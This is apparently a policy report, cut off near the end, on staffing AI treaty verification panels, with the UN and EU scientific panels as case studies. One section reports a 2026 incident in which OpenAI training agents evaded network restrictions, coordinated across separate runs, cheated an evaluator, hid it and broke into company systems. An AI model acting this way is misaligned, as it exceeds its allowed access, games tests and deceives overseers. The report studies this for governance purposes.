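# Selecting independent experts for AI treaty panels when expertise is concentrated in rival states and firms

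## The staffing problem and where AI expertise sits

A technical panel is a group of experts who give findings on technical facts that states or firms dispute. A treaty limiting AI would almost certainly need such panels, because its main rules would concern what happens inside data centres, where outsiders cannot see. No treaty of this kind is in force, and the UN's scientific panel on AI writes general assessments rather than settling disputes. But drafts exist, and they give experts a lot of influence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, would have a technical body assess whether inspectors, cameras and other checks give enough assurance that AI chips are doing only permitted work. If the body found that they did not, the chips would have to be switched off.

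Suppose one state accuses a company in a rival state of an undeclared training run. Training is the long computation that produces a model. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The company had declared that its largest cluster of chips was used all spring to answer customers' queries. The accuser argues that the cluster's power draw seems too high for that work, and that a model released in the summer seems too good to have been made without a new training run. The company answers that demand was heavy and that the new model is the old one with better tuning. A panel receives the activity logs, the records of where each chip was, and the results of tests on both models, and has to determine what the cluster was doing.

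Members of such a panel must understand the material well enough to notice what is wrong with it. They must have no ties to, and take no instructions from, anyone with a stake in the finding. Both states must also agree to their appointment and accept their findings.

Each requirement rules out candidates who meet the others. The people best able to tell a disguised training run from ordinary customer traffic have planned training runs themselves, and most of them work for a developer (a company that trains frontier models). That developer may well be the accused, or a competitor that would gain from a guilty finding. Excluding everyone with such a tie leaves plenty of able researchers, but few who have seen a run of the relevant size.

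An accused state has more to fear from a good foreign expert than from a mediocre one, and so has more reason to object to the good one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check in which a data-centre operator reports a workload in enough detail for a mutually trusted data centre to re-run part of it and check the declaration. This requires access to code, which in some futures would be among a government's closest secrets, on a par with the location of its nuclear weapons. In the ideal version, no person reads the code, and the trusted centre reports only whether the declaration is correct. A panel in a live dispute would probably want to look further, and anyone who can read the code well enough to judge it can also take the ideas home.

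Independence is easily confused with impartiality, which is readiness to judge on the evidence. An engineer at the accused company may be willing to find against it, while a retired professor with no ties to anyone may have spent ten years telling journalists that the company cheats. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could sway an expert's judgement, or reasonably appear to. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a wider definition from the ethicists Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, which also counts a loyalty or emotion that tends to make judgement less reliable than usual. Under that definition the professor has a conflict too, though no financial form would show it. Under either definition, an expert can have a conflict without acting on it.

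Selection rules mostly address independence rather than open-mindedness, because only an expert's ties leave records. Each case's panel is chosen from a roster, a standing list of approved experts. Vetting checks a candidate's competence, interests and security risk before appointment. Candidates also write a declaration of interests, and experts recuse themselves, or step aside, from any case that their interests touch.

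All of this depends on candidates declaring their interests accurately, and AI researchers have not been good at that. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) looked at a 2024 article on AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research; others had co-founded AI companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports several papers whose authors disclosed industry funding and then affirmed that they had no competing interests. It speculates that researchers often see such ties as irrelevant to their choices. If so, even honest candidates will fill in the form wrongly, and someone else has to check it.

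### Who trains the models

In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, or about 92%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Academia alone produced one. American institutions contributed to 50 of the models and Chinese institutions to 30, with South Korea third at 5. A model with authors in both the United States and China counts for both, so their combined share is at most 80 of 95, or 84%. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, account for 42 of the models.

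"Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Epoch picks the models by hand and admits some for historical significance or heavy citation. Counting only the largest training runs, the ones relevant to a treaty, would probably shrink the group further.

Outsiders also cannot learn what the companies do just by reading what they publish. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and only 4 with fully open training code. For several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Stanford HAI found no published figure for the model's size, the amount of training data or the training time. Training time is close to what the imagined panel has to work out.

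Most new AI specialists still go to companies, but the share has fallen. In its chapter on education, Stanford HAI counts 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took industry jobs in 2024, compared with 145 who went into academia and 9 who joined government. Industry's share was 65%, down from 77% in 2022, mainly because the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145 while the number entering industry barely changed. This is fairly good news for anyone hoping to find independent experts in 2035. The small number joining government is less encouraging, since a treaty's inspectorate would need the same sort of people.

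Many experienced AI researchers had already moved to industry by 2019. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. By the end of that period, the top 1% of earners in industry made $1.94 million a year, against $392,000 for the top 1% in academia. Researchers who moved permanently then wrote 65% fewer papers a year. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) finds the same shift among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. It also finds that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to an academic post. An appointing body that searches for panellists by publication record will therefore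 tend to find researchers who have not moved to industry, and outdated records of those who have.

Experts' nationalities are also less clear-cut than the model counts suggest. In the Census data, the American-born share of AI researchers in US industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, and the China-born share rose by 3.8. An engineer born in Chengdu and employed in California might face objections from either government or both.

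General knowledge of AI is not scarce outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States and nearly 184,000 in India, Germany, Britain, Canada and France combined. The dataset excludes China. But Britain, Canada and France each contributed to only one notable model in 2025. Someone in Toronto or Paris who knows the field thoroughly may never have taken part in a frontier training run, unless they once worked for an American or Chinese firm.

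### Company money and company machines

Universities seem a natural place to recruit because they produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with industry's 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, but their researchers have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A disputed training run would be far larger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, concentrates on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months.

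AI researchers seem to depend less on company money than one might guess, judging by the funding they acknowledge in print. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged industry funding, with a peak of 11% in 2020. They treat this as a lower bound. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite foundation models, the large general models on which other work builds. Only 2.6% acknowledged private money alone, and another 12.2% acknowledged a mix of private and public money, with charitable foundations counted as private. They could not identify a funder for 48% of the papers, though some of these may have had one.

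Counting papers probably understates the problem, because a panel appoints people, and one grant or consultancy can tie a professor to a company for years but appear in the acknowledgements of a single article. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received funding or fellowships from the company. The Census study found that from about 2017 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs.

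Joint work with companies is a closer tie than a grant, but studies differ on how common it is. Trišović and Sivaloganathan find that the share of computer science papers with an industry author fell from 19.2% in 2018–22 to 9.1% in 2023–25. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, also find a decline since a peak between 2018 and 2021, across 56,800 papers at five top conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg, who looked only at language processing, find industry authors on more than a third of papers in 2024, above the average of 28% since 2000. Today's frontier models came out of language processing, so that figure may be more relevant to a panel, but the samples differ too much to be sure.

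If the decline is real, it helps with independence but hurts competence. Professors who no longer write papers with developers have fewer interests to declare, but they also know less about what happens inside a developer. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that industry co-authors bring unwritten engineering know-how that people carry with them. Coakley and colleagues suspect that firms have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products.

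Chinese academics appear to receive unusually little company money. About 64% of the Chinese papers from 2023–25 in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data had public funding, the highest share of any group, and 0.6% had only private funding. But when a government is a party to a dispute, its grants are also ties to a party, whether they go to a Chinese academic or an American professor. No study of industry funding identifies these ties, and a rule that covers only company funding would miss them.

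### Which questions need which skill

Much of the work of verifying compliance needs no experience of training a frontier model, so treating "competence" as a single thing, as this report has so far, makes the staffing problem look worse than it is. Baker and colleagues divide compliance into whether the declared uses of large-scale computing obey the rules and whether there are undeclared uses. The first question requires checking whether models were developed as claimed and whether they have the properties the rules require, such as passing a test. The second requires checking whether known data centres can account for their computing and whether anyone has hidden ones. The evidence includes logs kept by the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, power meters, staff interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

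| Question before the panel | Skills held fairly widely | Skills held by few |
|---|---|---|
| Are there hidden data centres? | Reading satellite images, weighing intelligence, tracing chips | Almost none |
| Does the declared work account for all the chips' time? | Chip accounting, statistics | Knowing how efficiently a good team runs a cluster |
| Did a declared run happen as described? | Software forensics, re-running code and comparing results | Spotting code or data built to fool the re-run |
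| Are the logs and monitoring devices genuine? | Computer security, inspection for tampering | Knowing the inner design of a particular chip |
| Do the safety test results hold? | Test design, statistics | Judging whether the tests drew out all the model can do |
| Are the staff telling the truth? | Interviewing, protecting whistleblowers | Noticing that a technical answer is implausible |

Chip accounting requires both kinds of skill. A cluster of 10,000 chips running for 100 days provides 24 million chip-hours. If the logs cover only 15 million, any competent auditor will find the missing 9 million. But a careful company could cheat without leaving a gap. It could declare that serving its customers took all 24 million hours when a good team would have needed 14 million, and use the other 10 million to train a model. To catch that, an inspector has to know how efficiently the declared work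 could have been done. Baker and colleagues list a version of this among the unsolved research problems, which is to estimate the best achievable use of the chips and the expected power draw from a workload and a description of the cluster. The people best able to judge this run clusters for developers.

Re-running has a similar weakness. Software engineers and statisticians can repeat part of a declared run and check that the results match. Baker and colleagues describe the detection of code and data designed to pass such a partial check as another open problem. Detecting them requires someone who knows what normal training code looks like at this scale.

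Security experts are easier to find, since banks and armies also need to check whether logs are genuine. Experts on the chips themselves are the exception. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to chips from Nvidia, an American company, and reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If one side alleges a back door in the hardware, the best witnesses work for those two firms, and China would have obvious reasons to refuse them.

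In the opening dispute, ordinary auditors and forensic specialists could learn a lot from the power readings and the logs. But to test the company's claim that the new model is the old one with better tuning, the panel would need to know how much tuning can improve a model. That changes from year to year, and developers do not publish it. Only a small group of people know, and a panel without one of them would have to accept either the company's account or the accuser's without being able to test it.

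The first panels would probably depend on such people more than later ones. Baker and colleagues think states could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes with relatively little preparation, while chip-based and device-based checks will likely be possible to evade until research advances a good deal. Until then, a panel would have testimony and imperfect records, and its members would have to fill the gaps with their own judgement of what is plausible.

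Former employees of developers are the obvious compromise, but their knowledge quickly becomes outdated. Many bodies that appoint experts use a cooling-off period, a set time after leaving an employer during which an expert may not judge matters concerning it. Allen and Taufer estimate that the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months. If frontier training runs kept to that pace, an engineer who waited out a two-year cooling-off period would last have worked on runs that used about one twenty-eighth as much computing as those in dispute.

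## The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has already put American, Chinese and Russian experts on one AI panel. Each year, the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they write shorter briefs in between. Their mandate excludes military AI, and a treaty body would need far more power than they have. But the UN faced the same choices as a treaty body would about who proposes experts, how many may come from one country and what they must disclose. It also had to find them in the same pool, which is concentrated in rival states and firms.

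### From open call to appointment

The UN General Assembly set the rules for selecting the panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General first publishes criteria and invites applications. Candidates must disclose, as part of the nomination, any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality or independence, and members must continue to disclose such interests throughout their term. The Secretary-General then recommends forty names for the forty seats, weighing expertise, the mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for government nominees. The Assembly appoints the forty for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

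The resolution imposes a broad duty to disclose but sets almost no rules for handling the disclosures. It does not name anyone to read them, require their publication, list the interests that disqualify a candidate, or provide for recusal or a cooling-off period. States have no right to object to an individual candidate.

The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 applications per seat, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had to submit a form and a CV of at most three pages, and the positions were unpaid. Secretary-General Guterres explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for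 Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records that Guterres announced the forty names on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly voted eight days later.

The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. In the UN's official summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate objects to the panel "as currently constituted", even though it included two Americans, and calls it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Newsday reported two further complaints that bear more directly on selection. The delegate, Lauren Lovelace, was concerned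 about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The complaint about transparency has some merit. The FAQ gives the selection criteria, the number of applicants and the outcome, but no reasons for choosing one candidate over another. It also does not show which members governments nominated and which applied themselves.

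Russia's nomination of Andrei Neznamov became public in the debate, when Ukraine abstained because of him. Ukraine's delegate said that he managed a leading state-owned bank and that this raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. The panel's biography lists a smaller job, managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank, along with his role as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Those are still close ties to a state. But the Assembly voted on all forty names at once, so Ukraine had to either approve him with the other 39 or withhold its approval from everyone.

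The panel could start work despite American objections because it relies mostly on published research and its reports are not binding. A treaty panel that needed activity logs from an American data centre could not get them through a UN General Assembly vote.

### Passports and employers

The UN lists the forty members under 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Both Americans are academics: Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Haitao Song of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Jian Wang, director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. The United States and China together hold four of the forty seats, while the panel's *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) puts their shares of computing power in the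 world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and 15%, respectively.

No country dominates the panel when members are counted by country, but the short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show further ties to the United States. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each employ one member, and none of these four members is counted as American. Five more members counted under other countries have posts at universities in the United States.

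| Member | Country on the UN's list | American employer |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft (in Kenya) |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind (in Paris) |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce; Stanford University |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University |
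| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Columbia University |

Google DeepMind was founded in London but has an American owner. Including Kumar and Palmer, eleven members work for or have retired from American institutions, but only two of them count as American under the nationality cap.

The cap on affiliations does little to fill the gap, because it treats each employer separately. It would allow, for example, two members each from Microsoft, Google and Meta, provided that no more than two of them shared a nationality. The employers that have reached the cap are universities, Princeton and ETH Zurich, with two members each.

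A cap based on the employer's home country would catch these ties, but it would be hard on small countries, whose best-known AI researchers often work abroad. Only two of the nine people in the table could have stayed, and only if Kumar and Palmer had left. Senegal and Latvia might have found other candidates, but Saint Kitts and Nevis would probably have found it harder. Nationality also matters, because a government can put pressure on its citizens, or on their relatives at home, wherever those citizens work. A treaty would probably need to count both nationality and employer, and to accept that each limit shrinks the pool of candidates.

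No biography names OpenAI, Anthropic or a leading Chinese developer as a current employer. Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, comes closest on the Chinese side. Alibaba was among the three companies with the most notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Wang has run Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. A biography would not show whether he still holds Alibaba shares, but a declaration of interests would.

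Few people have worked on a frontier training run, and no panel member's biography mentions planning one, though the entries are only two or three lines long and may leave such work out. Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation, and Nickel works on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend) and on the democratic governance of frontier AI. Leslie Teo, the member from Singapore, has experience of building models from leading the development of SEA-LION, a large language model for Southeast Asia, though presumably at a much smaller scale than Google's. A treaty could not simply use this panel to decide whether a cluster had been serving customers or training a model, because most of its members were chosen for other expertise: children's rights, computer vision, the philosophy of technology, drug and health research, or languages that AI companies neglect.

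An earlier proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have distinguished company experts more clearly from other experts. It recommended a separate advisory council for industry, with seats for large developers and smaller firms, and suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The Assembly adopted neither idea. Company employees can be full members, and only the two caps limit their number.

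### How much say governments should have

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that states agreed fairly easily to keep big technology companies at a distance but disagreed about government influence. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side in this dispute, but his account fits the resulting text, which allows governments to nominate experts and requires the Secretary-General only to consider them.

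The states could not agree on detailed operating principles either, so they passed a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. Oweke contrasts this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, and its counterpart for biodiversity. In both, a plenary of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. That gives governments a stake in the outcome, and it is slow, with an IPCC assessment taking six or seven years. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs set its rules, so they have to write the conflict-of-interest policy that would bind them.

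On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. Four months later, in June 2026, the co-chairs, Maria Ressa, a journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, returned to the Assembly to answer questions. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest "in practice", given that many members had ties to major technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes.

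Ressa's answer, in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), is the fullest public account of the safeguards so far. Members keep their disclosures up to date. The panel has confidentiality arrangements, narrow roles for the people who support the members, and strict limits on who may enter meetings or see documents. When someone suspects undue influence, the members discuss it among themselves. These safeguards are sensible, and most of them protect the panel from outsiders. Ressa did not mention a rule for when the panel is discussing a member's employer, or anyone with the power to make that member step aside.

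Bengio said that at an April retreat in Madrid, members had worried that one person might hold up the entire report. They agreed that at the final sign-off, any member could have a disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not veto the text. No member recorded a disagreement. The *Preliminary Report* carries a disclaimer that it represents a broad consensus and that no member need endorse every point. In June, Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. Neither co-chair addressed this in the meeting, though delegations could also send questions in writing.

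Governments pressed the panel even without a formal channel for doing so. India wanted it to give AI's opportunities as much attention as the risks. China asked for practical recommendations, which the panel has no mandate to make. Russia asked it to stay politically neutral and leave out military AI. The United States did not speak. Ressa distinguished interest, which she thought healthy, from interference.

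The UN's own staff are a third possible source of influence. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The resolution therefore refers to "system-wide capacities". In practice, that office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the telecommunication union and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the applicants. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. That is a stronger guarantee than the IPCC has, since governments approve its summaries line by line. But it does not cover the choice of members, in which UN staff had a large part.

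### Donors and declarations

The resolution gives the panel no budget. It calls for secretariat support from existing resources and encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary, publicly disclosed contributions. At the June meeting, Bengio told delegates that more retreats like the one in Madrid would be vital and asked them to keep funding such retreats. Panel members are unpaid, and most had two or three panel meetings a week that spring. Someone else has to pay their salaries while they attend, presumably an American technology company in at least four cases.

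Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, name the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. They found no amounts, no conditions, no breakdown between money and in-kind help, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they complain that the public has to take its independence on trust.

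Members' interests extend beyond the four famous employers. Román Orús, from Spain, co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. Piotr Sankowski, from Poland, co-founded MIM Solutions, and Vukosi Marivate, from South Africa, co-founded Lelapa AI. Savarese has both a company and a university to declare. The academics may have grants, consultancies or shares that their biographies would not list, and researchers often fail to recognise these as conflicts. The UN will catch them through a confidential form if somebody checks it carefully. Publishing the form would also let journalists and rival governments check it, and they have the most reason to do so.

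Tucker and colleagues compare how three other bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts the forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel also keeps forms confidential, but no equivalent committee has been announced. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing full declarations, setting up a standing committee with recusal rules, and replacing national donations with pooled funds.

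A treaty panel would need the recusal rules more than the other remedies, because a panel of five judging a company cannot tolerate a member with a stake in it. Forty people summarising a whole field can tolerate one such member, because the other 39 will read what that member writes.

The critics have ties as well. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts are disclosed at the foot of the page.

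### The brief on OpenAI

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed an incident at a named company, a task much closer to a treaty panel's work. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They had also broken into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The summary in the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that no human directed the individual steps.

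The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, an outside investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research, and collected no evidence of its own. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel is more concerned that the way companies now train agents can give those agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The brief makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

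The panel's 40 members, who come from 37 countries including Russia and China, published a fairly blunt assessment of OpenAI, an American company, within about two months of the events. That is encouraging for anyone who expects politics to deadlock an international panel. But OpenAI had admitted the incident and the facts were largely agreed, so the panel had to interpret them but did not have to choose between two governments' accounts.

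Three panel members also had an interest in the answer. They work for Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft, which has long been one of OpenAI's largest investors. The press release mentions no recusals. The three may have stepped aside, or they may have taken part without affecting the outcome. The panel has no published recusal rule that would settle which happened.

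Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, the companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN has acknowledged the conflicts. The UN's FAQ contains no such acknowledgement and still lists disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards. Ties through donors are a harder problem than ties through employers, because a funder may back both an AI company and a safety institute, and a scientist at the institute may never have dealt with the company. The resolution's wording, "financial, professional and personal interests", is broad enough to cover such indirect ties but doesn't specify when they should count.

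Other critics objected to how the panel had interpreted the incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak restraints, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. The critics blame the company's security and oversight, and think ordinary legal liability would deal with the problem better than research into the agents' goals. The press release shows that the panel did fault the cybersecurity, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. Under a treaty, that emphasis would matter a great deal, and whoever chooses the panel's disciplines would have some influence over it. If an AI system started a forbidden training run, alignment researchers might investigate what had gone wrong in the model, while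 security engineers or lawyers might investigate who had failed to secure it.

Bengio's views attract similar criticism. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* contends that his concern with existential risk shaped the *Preliminary Report*'s definition of AI, and that the definition draws attention away from the people who build and use it. Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report's priorities resemble the research agendas of the panel's most prominent members, though they say they do not doubt those members' integrity. The panel's choice of autonomous agents as the topic of its first brief gives this criticism some support. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio singled out such agents as a key emerging risk at a summit session in February 2026. But the agents had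 just broken into another company's systems, and a panel led by someone else might well have picked the same subject. A declaration of interests does not help here, because Bengio's views are already well known.

That February session was about the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs. Its writers draft the text and governments nominate a group of advisers, so each state has a known person in the process who does not write the report. On the UN panel, a government's nominee becomes one of the forty authors if the Secretary-General accepts the name. When Britain asked in June how the panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, Ressa replied that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's risks and impacts. A government that distrusted the Safety Report would therefore have little reason to accept the UN panel's assessment as an independent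 check on it.

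## The EU's panel of independent AI experts

The European Union has written into law much of what the UN left its co-chairs to work out. The EU's AI Act regulates AI in the European market, and the European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. A scientific panel of sixty experts advises that office. No employee of an AI company may sit on the panel, members' declarations of interests are public, and Commission officials judge whether an interest is a conflict. The panel cannot punish anyone, but it advises on particular companies and its warnings can lead to an investigation, so a treaty body could learn more from it than from the UN's panel.

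### Who may join

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the selection rules. Experts apply through an open call, and the European Commission picks up to sixty for renewable two-year terms. Governments have no formal right to nominate anyone, although a public authority may vouch for a candidate's expertise. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven knowledge of at least one of eight subjects. One subject was measuring the computing used in training and verifying companies' claims about it, which is very close to what the imagined dispute over the cluster requires.

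During their term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider. The Act uses "provider" to mean a supplier of AI systems or general-purpose models, so the ban covers many more firms than the few that train frontier models. It would have excluded the four employees of American technology companies who sit on the UN panel.

The regulation refers to relationships "which could affect" the expert's independence, but it is unclear whether those words narrow only the ban on contracts or also the ban on jobs. The Commission's call leaves them out. Without them, the ban on contracts could exclude a professor who pays for a ChatGPT subscription, since that is a contract with OpenAI.

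Every applicant must fill in a declaration of interests. The form asks about the past five years of jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making or advisory boards, and research support, including support for the applicant's research entity. Applicants must also list patents, any current investment in one company that exceeds €10,000 or carries 5% of the votes, and any post in which they defended an opinion in the field. They must declare relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, parents and children. The Commission publishes the members' forms and CVs, but takes technical measures to keep the forms out of search results.

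The European Commission told applicants that AI Office staff would check public information, such as applicants' publications, for possible conflicts of interest, and that a declared interest would not automatically disqualify anyone. If officials decide that an interest amounts to a conflict, they either reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from drafting, from certain discussions or from voting on certain items.

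The nationality rules leave the Commission less discretion. They apply to thirty countries, made up of the EU's 27 members and the three that belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) through the trade association EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each country gets between one and three seats, provided that a qualified national applies and the panel can still cover its subjects. Giving each country one seat fills half the panel before any candidates from different countries are compared. Nationals of the thirty countries must also hold at least four-fifths of the seats.

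According to Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, the quotas arose because the regulation needed the member states' approval, and they used this to press for national seats. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work, and urged the Commission to use the exception.

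Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list. The Commission may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality and appoint a replacement from the list. A treaty panel would need a similar list, because a conflict of interest discovered during a case could otherwise leave a seat empty for months. Neither companies nor governments have a right to object to any expert on the EU panel.

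### Three people to a task

The Commission can assign each of the panel's tasks to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. When choosing them, it consults the chair and considers expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. It can therefore avoid assigning a member with a tie to one company to work on that company's models, but still assign them to work on another's. The Commission may also hire a member to evaluate a model. It must then consider whether this would compromise the member's current panel task and, if so, reassign the task.

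The Commission considers security when it assigns work and when a rapporteur asks to read a company's documents, but security is not a criterion for joining the panel. The rapporteur must promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explain how the team will keep them confidential, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk. An expert whom the Commission does not fully trust can therefore be a full member without ever seeing a company's secrets. This suits the Commission, but under a treaty the United States and China would argue over every use of the power to withhold work or documents on security grounds, because the regulation does not define a security concern and gives the excluded expert no appeal.

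The panel must ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. At least a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, must authorise the rapporteur to make the request, and the Office decides whether it is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Issuing an alert requires a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office can then act on the alert or close it. An alert can lead the Commission to demand information, evaluate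 the model and request changes.

If an alert rests on a company's confidential documents, up to 57 of the 60 members will have to vote without having read them. They will rely on what three colleagues tell them, so the choice of those three matters much more than the balance of the whole panel.

The Commission chooses the experts, and its AI Office also helps run the secretariat, manages conflicts of interest, controls access to documents and receives the panel's alerts. Article 68 of the AI Act forbids the experts to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. Still, the rules protect the panel far better from companies than from the Commission, and a company under investigation might reasonably complain that the investigator had picked the experts.

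### The sixty members

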